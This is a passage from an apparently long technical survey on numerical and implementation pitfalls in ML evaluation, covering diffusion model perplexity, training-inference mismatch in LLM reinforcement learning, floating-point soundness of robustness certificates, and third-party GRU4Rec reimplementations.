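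Reporting both perplexity and entropy may still not settle which model is better. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by making small changes in temperature that kept every entropy in a plausible range. They recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing the curves of perplexity against entropy. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) follows this approach.

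*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) examines the sampler itself and reports divergence and entropy separately. For LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, increasing the number of steps from 8 to 64 lowered the average negative log-probability per token from 4.30 to 2.92, or perplexity from about 74 to 19. Lower entropy accounted for 1.31 of that 1.38 drop and lower divergence for 0.08. The 32-bit cut-off has little effect with so few steps, so falling perplexity can reflect lost diversity even without the numerical error.

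### Masked and left-to-right models today

At small scale, left-to-right models still outperform the standard masked ones. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested public models on OpenWebText and had nine people compare 35-word openings. A higher rating means people preferred the text more often.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Entropy | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
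| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1555 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 1511 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 1406 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.62 | 1349 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 1594 |
| The 400 commonest tokens, repeated in order | 19.6 | 5.93 | not rated |

Plaid's lead over real web pages suggests that the ratings are rough. Plaid is a diffusion model, but it adds noise to continuous vectors instead of masking tokens, and with 1.3 billion parameters it is several times larger than the others. The last row is a deliberate trick that outputs the same fixed list of common tokens every time. It beats every masked model on perplexity and has the highest entropy, because entropy measures variety within a text and not between texts. Franca and Tong therefore recommend measures that compare whole collections of generated and real text. The left-to-right model had the best average ranking across six such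 measures, and MDLM ranked highest among the masked models.

The left-to-right model still has lower perplexity than MDLM when a stronger scorer, Llama-2 7B, replaces GPT-2. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* reports 15.95 for the left-to-right model and 33.88 for MDLM with 1,024 steps.

For large models, the main argument for diffusion is speed. In *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the commercial systems Seed Diffusion, Mercury Coder and Gemini Diffusion as comparable to the best left-to-right models and much faster, but they were surveying earlier work and did not test those systems themselves. In their own experiments with small models, they trained MDLM to imitate a left-to-right teacher, which lowered its generative perplexity by 10.5%.

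## Training and generation engines that disagree: reinforcement learning of language models

Rounding can also distort the training of a language model. Most reinforcement learning systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients from them with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they round differently and so give the same text slightly different probabilities. The standard gradient formula assumes the probabilities are identical. A training run that violates this assumption can improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

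### The on-policy assumption

The policy gradient, E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], is an average over responses drawn from the policy π. It is the right gradient only if training is *on-policy*, which means that the responses used for an update come from the policy that the update changes. If they come from a different policy μ, training is *off-policy*. The program then computes

Σ μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y),

while the correct gradient has π(y) in place of μ(y).

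Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. The training program gives the first token a probability of 0.80, the generating program gives it 0.78, and both tokens earn a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the correct gradient is zero. The derivatives of log π with respect to the first token's logit are 0.2 and −0.8, as in the KL penalty example, so the program computes

0.78 × 0.2 + 0.22 × (−0.8) = −0.02.

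The update therefore makes the first token less likely for no reason. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes this error, the drift, as a pull toward the generating program's policy where the expected reward is positive and a push away from it where that reward is negative. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt doesn't remove the drift, because the expected reward is above that average partway through a promising response and below it after a mistake.

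### Why the engines differ

Using two programs makes training faster. An inference engine such as vLLM generates many responses at once, one token at a time. A training engine such as FSDP then processes all the tokens of each finished response in parallel and computes the gradient. The two engines use different GPU routines, which add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they can compute different probabilities for the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in August that this difference unintentionally turns on-policy training into off-policy training. Researchers now call the difference *training–inference mismatch*.

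The training and generation engines assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared the two engines on a sentence that began "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The probabilities nearly matched at most words, but at "that" the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. During one training run, the average gap in log-probability stayed small, while the largest gap in a batch came close to 1, meaning the two engines' probabilities for that token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

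Small gaps can also add up, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the training engine's probability is 1.001 times the generating engine's at every token, the ratio for a response of 5,000 tokens is

1.001^5000 ≈ 148.

If the gaps are equally large but have random signs, they mostly cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is then typically about 0.001 × √5000 ≈ 0.07 in magnitude, so the ratio is around 1.07 or 0.93.

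### A gap that ordinary monitoring misses

GRPO and similar methods often make several updates from one batch of responses. To account for changes in the policy during these updates, they multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability before the updates, and they clip that ratio to keep the policy from moving too far. Many programs compute both probabilities in the training engine. As Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) note in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, the ratio then starts at exactly 1 even if the generation engine gave the token a different probability. Clipping does not correct this initial gap between the engines.

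Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of the mismatch by building a generating engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with VeXact and with vLLM, using a plain policy gradient without clipping. The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since only the generating engine differed, the mismatch was enough to cause the collapse.

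They also trained a smaller model with GRPO, computing both probabilities in the training engine. With vLLM, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while with VeXact it stayed near 0.93. Yet the usual estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed similar in the two runs over the first 700 steps.

Re-running the vLLM experiment would produce the same kind of gap because it would use the same two engines. A simple property test records the probability that each engine gives to every generated token and compares the two. The swift training library's documentation on *training inference mismatch* describes a setting that logs such comparisons without changing the training.

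### Reweighting the responses

If the engines disagree, *importance sampling* can correct the gradient. The program multiplies each response's contribution by the weight

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y).

The weight is above 1 for responses that the generating engine produces too rarely and below 1 for those it produces too often. Since μ(y) · w(y) = π(y), the weighted average is again the correct gradient. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.80/0.78 ≈ 1.026 and 0.20/0.22 ≈ 0.909, and the false gradient of −0.02 disappears.

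The correction is right on average but can be very noisy for long responses, because a few of them may receive enormous weights. One measure of this is the effective sample size, which swift defines as

1 / E[(w / E[w])²].

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, equals 1 when all the weights are equal. If the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the variance of their sum over 5,000 tokens is 5,000 × 0.03² = 4.5. The effective sample size is then e^−4.5, or about 1.1%, so a batch of 512 responses would be equivalent to about six equally weighted ones.

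Programs reduce the noise by accepting some bias. *Truncated* importance sampling replaces w with min(w, C) for some limit C, and *masked* importance sampling discards responses whose weight exceeds C. Weighting each token separately avoids multiplying thousands of ratios, but it is also biased because it corrects the choice of each token and not the probability of reaching the text before it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop paper by Yao, Liu and their colleagues, recommends truncated weights. The training framework verl now documents a family of such corrections.

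Where a program truncates also matters. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same disturbance inside the model changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a near-certain one. They therefore limit the weight of a token with probability p to

1 + λ(1 − p).

With their default λ of 2.3, the limit is about 3.1 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.2 for one with probability 0.9. They trained a small Qwen model on grade-school math and averaged its accuracy over five sets of math problems. Accuracy was 31.0% with no correction, 31.4% with a fixed limit of 2 on each token's weight, 32.5% with untruncated token weights and 34.8% with the new limit. A fixed limit of 1.13, which truncated about as many tokens as the new method, reduced accuracy to 8.9%. On a much larger model, accuracy was only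 1.6 points higher with the new limit than with no correction.

The best correction also depends on why the two policies differ. Many systems save time by letting the generating engine keep using old weights while the training engine updates its own. Li and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps and compared this lag with a purely numerical gap, created by running the generating engine in 8-bit arithmetic. One of the corrections they tested, score centering, subtracts the average of ∇log π under the generating engine's policy. In the two-token example, that average is the false gradient of −0.02.

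| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit generation | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training reached 46.5%. Score centering fully compensated for the numerical gap between the engines, which stays about the same size during training. It failed with old weights because the gap they cause grows with every update, and the bias left in one update makes the next gap larger.

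Even a perfectly corrected gradient improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but users normally get their answers from an inference engine. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment gap in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of it. In the first ten steps of one run with vLLM, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one the reward implied, and none did with VeXact. Still, their best combination of truncated token weights and rejected responses stayed close to the VeXact run, so corrections can work well in practice. But they took the thresholds from earlier work, and they warn that choosing them remains largely ad hoc without a matched engine for comparison.

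### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi and colleagues propose reducing the gap itself by switching from BF16, the usual number format, to FP16. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors in FP16 are about eight times smaller. But the largest FP16 number is only about 66,000, while BF16 goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, almost the same range as 32-bit numbers. Very small gradients can also round to zero in FP16. Programs avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards. BF16 doesn't need this extra step, which helped make it the standard.

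Ordinary benchmark scores do not show the difference. Qi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of competition problems, with 32 responses to each question and two limits on total length.

| Format | AMC 2023, 8K tokens | AIME 2024, 8K tokens | AMC 2023, 32K tokens | AIME 2024, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50.4 | 22.6 | 62.4 | 29.9 |
| FP16 | 50.6 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
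| 32-bit | 51.5 | 22.3 | 62.4 | 28.4 |

No format is consistently better. But the mismatch between the probabilities that the training and generation engines gave to whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The BF16 mismatch also grew with the length of the response.

To see how this affects training, they selected 1,460 math problems that the model initially solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. They ran the experiment in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

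| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked response weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the stable BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. With FP16, the choice of training method made little difference. Training in BF16 was also stable when the generation engine used 32-bit arithmetic, but generation then took nearly three times as long.

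### The dispute over causes

Qi and colleagues blame the low precision of BF16 for the mismatch. Their experiments show convincingly that more precision helps, but later work has found causes that changing the number format doesn't remove.

In *mixture-of-experts* models, each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router selects a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference between the training and generation engines can change the router's choice and send the token through different experts. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify this as the main source of instability in such models. To address it, they record the experts chosen during generation and use the same ones in training.

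In September 2026, Yu and colleagues measured how much routing contributes to the disagreement between the engines. They gave both engines the same weights and text, then compared the log-probabilities of likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. They tested a mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers and, for comparison, a *dense* model, which has no experts to choose between.

| Model and position | Standard deviation of the gap | Share of gaps above 0.5 |
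|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| Experts, same choice in every layer | 0.240 | 4.5% |
| Experts, different choice in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.4% |
| Experts, different choice in seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.5% |

In the mixture-of-experts model, the engines chose different experts in at least one layer at 92% of positions. BF16 rounding could explain the dense model's gaps and most of the mixture-of-experts model's. But the largest gap in the mixture-of-experts model was 10.47, a factor of about 35,000 in probability, compared with 1.0 in the dense model. Yu and colleagues conclude that routing amplifies the extremes but is not the only cause, because even where the engines chose the same experts, the gaps were three times as wide as the dense model's. Disagreements earlier in the text may account for some of this. Yu and colleagues did not force the engines to use the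 same experts, so their measurements can't establish how much routing contributes to the largest gaps.

In Yu and colleagues' training comparison, FP16 raised average accuracy by less than 0.3 points on each of three mixture-of-experts models, although Qi and colleagues had seen clear gains with a model of the same kind. The tasks may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues trained on grade-school problems, and responses in one sample of 4,000 averaged only about 128 tokens, so gaps between the engines had little chance to accumulate. They also compared final accuracy, whereas the largest benefit of FP16 in the earlier work was to prevent collapse.

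Ke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, focus on where rounding happens. Two programs that both store their answers in BF16 can disagree, because a GPU can either perform two operations separately, rounding the intermediate result to BF16, or *fuse* them and keep the intermediate result in 32 bits. Suppose the first operation gives 1.003 and the second multiplies by 3. If the operations are separate, 1.003 is rounded to 1 and the answer is 3. If they are fused, the product is 3.009, which rounds to 3.016 in BF16.

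Compiling a model fuses many of its operations. Ke and colleagues trained a small model with compilation on or off in each engine. Training was stable when both engines used the same setting and collapsed when the settings differed. When the training engine was uncompiled, turning off compilation in the generating engine restored stability without increasing precision.

They then changed the training engine to keep intermediate results in 32 bits where vLLM does. For four dense Qwen-family models, doing this only in RoPE, the operation that encodes each token's position in the text, was enough to prevent collapse. In three models that they measured before training, the RoPE change reduced the average gap between the engines by only 22%, 3% and 9%. This suggests that the average gap is a poor predictor of the effect on training, perhaps because errors at some points in the network matter far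 more than errors elsewhere. Keeping 32-bit results in a different operation, SwiGLU, even widened the gap in two of the three models.

These results suggest that low precision alone doesn't explain the instability, because BF16 training was stable once the engines rounded in the same places. Precision still affects how large the differences become when the engines round in different places. The experiments covered only math problems and one family of dense models, so they don't show whether matching the rounding would also stop routers in mixture-of-experts models from choosing different experts.

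*Beyond Precision* (2026) questions whether the mismatch is a fixed numerical fault. It links the mismatch to noisy gradients and to changes in the model during training, and reports that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer stabilizes training and keeps the mismatch small. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant, but they deliberately studied short runs that had not collapsed. Rounding may therefore start the mismatch, and unstable training may enlarge it.

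### Deterministic engines and matching engines

An engine is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Two deterministic engines can still assign different probabilities to every token. Re-running a training system that uses both could exactly reproduce its rewards and its biased gradients.

As described earlier, the text a server generates can depend on how many other requests it is handling. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After Thinking Machines switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the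 deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

This allows the engines to agree, but only if the training engine performs the same arithmetic. Thinking Machines changed their training engine to match and compared three runs. The reward collapsed in the run without a correction, but training went smoothly with importance sampling or with identical engines. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other factors that can prevent agreement by changing the results, including the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share a layer.

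The teams behind vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan checked every GPU routine used to compute the probabilities and made the two engines agree bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a small model earned a higher reward over 100 steps than it did with mismatched engines, but training was 2.4 times slower. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a later system that matches the engines for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and makes each training step only 25% slower.

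Jiang matched the engines and saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. That test was too short to rule out a later benefit, since the mismatched run by Zhong and colleagues began to degrade only after step 280. But Jiang also cites a report from the company Fireworks that the reward in a run with a large mismatch collapsed much sooner, at around step 20, while a run with matching engines remained stable.

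## Robustness certificates proved for real numbers and computed in floating point

Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee about a finished classifier. Small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can change an image classifier's answer. Researchers call the altered images *adversarial examples*. A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that none exists within a stated distance of a given input. The proofs apply to real numbers, but computers round both when they run the classifier and when they calculate the certificate.

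### What a certificate promises

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a radius R such that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the ordinary straight-line distance between two inputs written as lists of numbers. A method is *sound* if every radius it issues has this property.

For a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w·x + b, the largest sound radius is the distance to the decision boundary:

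R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Neural networks have no such simple formula. One approach analyzes the network itself. Exact verifiers turn the question into an optimization problem and search until they find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. Faster methods pass upper and lower bounds through the layers, but may fail to certify a robust input. The methods that need the least computation compute a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the difference between two answers' scores can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the top answer's score exceeds every other score by more than L · ε, no input change of size ε or less can alter the answer.

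The other approach, *randomized smoothing*, works for much larger networks because it never looks inside them. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within

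R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so an answer that dominates for one must be common for the other. Programs typically estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

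### A linear classifier with too large a radius

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. A classifier answers "yes" if x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 is positive and "no" otherwise, so w = (1, 1) and ‖w‖ = √2. At the input (0, 0) the score is −0.9 and the answer is "no". The exact radius and the computed one are

0.9 / 1.41421… = 0.6364…

0.9 / 1.41 = 0.638.

The computer has rounded √2 down, which makes the radius too large. The input (0.451, 0.451) is 0.6378 away from (0, 0), just inside the computed radius. Its score is 0.902 − 0.9 = 0.002, so the answer changes to "yes". The score involves no rounding, so the error is only in the certificate. Anyone who re-runs the calculation will get 0.638 again.

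Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such inputs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. For linear classifiers, their program moves from the input straight toward the decision boundary, stops at the certified radius, and tries thousands of neighboring floating-point values. One image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925. The program found an image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labeled differently.

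For neural networks, they first found an adversarial example and then had the verifier check a radius equal to the example's distance from the original input. A sound verifier would have rejected every such radius.

| Classifier | Certification method | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | About 50% |
| 45 linear classifiers, each for two digits | Exact formula | Up to 23.2% |
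| Tiny network for the digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN (bounds) | 2.6% |
| Network for all ten digits | Exact optimization | 15.8% |
| The same design with hidden weights forced positive | Exact optimization | 60.8% |

These rates are somewhat inflated because the computed distance can itself be rounded down. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to be within the radius, the rates fell to about 5% for random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the digit classifiers. They did not apply the stricter test to networks.

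The violations are also tiny. For the random classifiers, the errors in the radius were around 10⁻¹⁵. Jin and colleagues produced an error of about 1,000, but with inputs of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths. The radius is then above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is less than one part in a trillion.

### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Jin and colleagues also reported violating up to 21% of smoothing certificates, but that result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022), and they point out that an attacker who tries many candidates against a noisy majority vote will sometimes succeed by luck. The original figures fit this explanation, since the highest rate fell from 21.1% to 4.8% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000.

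Voráček and Hein found another, much larger failure in classifiers built to demonstrate it. Rounding can reveal which input the noise was added to. In three-digit arithmetic, adding noise to 0 can easily give 0.004, whereas adding noise to 1.23 can give 0 or 0.01 but never 0.004, because that would need noise of −1.226, which has four digits. The noisy copies of the two inputs therefore overlap less than the proof assumes.

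Their simplest classifier answers 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. With real numbers the equation always holds, so the answer is always 1 and any radius is correct. In floating-point arithmetic, it holds for nearly all noisy copies of a but fails for many other numbers. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a gave the answer 1, which certified a radius of 1.26. But at 0, only 0.82 away, just 46% of the copies gave 1, so the smoothed answer was 0.

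An image contains thousands of numbers that can be checked in this way. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that labels 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, each with a certified radius of 3, even though every one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier can be built from standard network layers, and a dishonest company could combine it with an ordinary network to get impressive certificates on a test set it knew in advance. For the ordinary networks Voráček and Hein tested, however, the usual certificates hardly differed from ones that allow for rounding.

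### Rounding in the deployed network

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the classifier's own arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Its certificates contain no rounding errors, but they describe a network that also computes without rounding.

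Murray ran three image classifiers in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and found false certificates for all of them, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search around the certified test images found none.

Murray then altered the digit network's weights to add a million to each value in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. With real numbers the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values make rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, it refuted 204 and 370, or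 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss adversarial examples.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks whose behavior depends on how they are run. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested detected the second network's change, but none detected a change triggered by a precision other than the verifier's own. All eight also missed a network designed to misbehave under a rare order of additions, although that misbehavior never appeared in the eight environments tried.

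The danger therefore depends heavily on who supplied the network. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is unlikely to invalidate a useful certificate for an honestly trained model, but a certificate offers little protection against a supplier who wants to defeat it.

Mistakes in the certifier can cause larger errors than rounding. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. That code certified one model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded at an even higher rate. The survey also warns about the power method, a common way to estimate Lipschitz constants. The method approaches the right value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large.

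### Interval arithmetic and the order of operations

*Interval arithmetic* accounts for rounding error by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius lies between 0.633 and 0.639. The program reports 0.633, which is below the exact 0.6364. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not make certificates sound, because the error depends on the data and the model. With interval arithmetic, the attack by Jin and colleagues on random linear classifiers never succeeded. They left its use in neural network verifiers to later work.

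Interval arithmetic reliably contains the exact result, but it may not contain the result that another computer gets. Consider this sum in three-digit arithmetic:

4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 − 1,000.

When the numbers are added from left to right, every step is exact and the interval is [10, 10]. A computer that starts with 1,000 loses the 4, the 4 and the 2 in turn, because the next number it can represent is 1,010. Its answer is 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding rule. Interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same precision, but many parallel programs don't have a fixed order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst possible order is computationally intractable in general.

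Murray avoids this problem with an error bound that holds for any order of additions. The certifier requires

lead − L · ε − E > 0,

where E limits how much rounding can change the lead, both at the input itself and anywhere within ε of it. The table shows the share of test inputs certified. The last column uses an extra 64-bit run of the network to tighten E.

| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With an extra 64-bit run |
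|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Each certificate takes at most about 16 milliseconds to compute on a laptop. In 64-bit arithmetic the correction does not reduce the number of certified inputs, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none. The method assumes standard rounding to the nearest number and does not cover fused operations or specialized GPU routines, which also caused problems in reinforcement learning. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

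### Sound smoothing

Voráček and Hein repair randomized smoothing by rounding each noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values before it enters the network. Since only finitely many values are then possible, the program can draw the rounded values directly, without adding noise in floating-point arithmetic. It does this using random integers and a table of thresholds calculated in advance to high precision. In the one-number example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which excludes the conflicting input 0.82 away.

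The repair has only small drawbacks for images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same noise for every image, and 31.70 seconds with fresh noise each time. With σ = 0.25, the network correctly classified 60.0% of images with a certified radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% under the usual method. Inputs that don't already lie on a grid need extra work or a slightly smaller radius.

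The remaining assumption is that the coin tosses are fair, and ordinary software only simulates these. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate it. But the deployed network must behave like the one sampled to compute the certificate, and a different GPU or number format could change its behavior.

### Verification practice in 2026

Many leading verifiers still assume real arithmetic throughout. Murray includes among them α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. PyRAT, which came third, is an exception. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

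The competition has had to decide what counts as a violation when computers give different results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that judges could therefore have had to accept both a proof from one tool and a counterexample to it from another. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organizers compute the network's output with fixed software versions. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the organizers do not penalize a tool that proved the opposite. They acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

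Another option is to verify the program that will run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of an error that this can catch. In real arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code for which the correct verdict was known, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%.

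## Reimplemented baselines: the GRU4Rec recommender

A paper can also misrepresent someone else's method. Papers usually compare a new method with older ones, called baselines, in a table of scores, and claim that the new method is better. That claim depends on each row's scores coming from the method named in that row. GRU4Rec is a common baseline in research on recommender systems, but several public programs with that name compute something else.

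### Predicting the next click

GRU4Rec predicts which item a website visitor will click next, using only the clicks from the same visit, or session. Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues designed it for shops and video sites that often can't recognize returning visitors (*Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2015).

The program represents a session as a list of numbers called the hidden state. After each click, a neural network layer called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates the hidden state. Each item has a list of learned numbers called its embedding. The program scores each item by taking the dot product of its embedding and the hidden state, then recommends the items with the highest scores.

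Several additions adapt the GRU to recommendation:

- **Session-parallel batches.** The program trains on many sessions side by side, taking one click from each at a time. When a session ends, another takes its place and starts with a hidden state of zero.
- **Negative sampling.** A site may have hundreds of thousands of items, so training compares the clicked item with only a sample of the others, the negatives. Some are the items clicked in the other sessions of the batch, and the program can draw more, typically 2,048.
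- **Shared embeddings.** The program can use the same embedding to read an item as input and to score it.
- **Special loss functions.** A follow-up by Hidasi and Karatzoglou, *Recurrent Neural Networks with Top-k Gains for Session-based Recommendations* (2017), recommends two.

The first loss is cross-entropy. If the clicked item has score rᵢ, the loss is

−log(e^rᵢ / Σ e^rⱼ),

where the sum covers the clicked item and the negatives. The fraction is the *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities. The second loss, BPR-max, is

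−log Σ sⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + λ Σ sⱼ rⱼ²,

where both sums cover only the negatives. The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights sⱼ favor the negatives with the highest scores. The last term, whose strength is λ, keeps the negatives' scores close to zero. An earlier loss gave all negatives equal weight. Most of them already score far below the clicked item and teach the model nothing, so adding more negatives diluted the gradient.

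The official code page, hidasib's *GRU4Rec*, says that the new losses and the extra negatives together improved accuracy by 30% over the original version.

### Six unofficial versions

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, compared the official GRU4Rec code with six reimplementations. Researchers had good reason to rewrite GRU4Rec because the official code uses Theano, a discontinued deep-learning library. Papers had also reported inconsistent results for GRU4Rec. Two of the six versions were written in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow or its interface Keras, and two came from larger collections, Microsoft Recommenders and Recpack. RecSys, the field's main conference, lists both collections as useful evaluation frameworks. For each version, Hidasi and Czapp checked whether the architecture matched the original, which features were missing and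 what bugs the code contained.

The Microsoft version shares little with the original beyond the name and the GRU layer. It takes item categories as an extra input and requires sequences of equal length. It scores every pair of hidden state and item with a second neural network instead of a dot product, which is so slow that the accompanying example ranks only 50 items. Hidasi and Czapp left this version out of their measurements.

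The other five have the right architecture, but none supports shared embeddings. Torch-GRU4Rec has nearly all the other main features, while KerasGRU4Rec has no negative sampling and only one of the two recommended losses. In their conference slides, Hidasi and Czapp count 26 errors across the five, from typing mistakes that stop the program to faults that would require a rewrite.

### Three of the bugs

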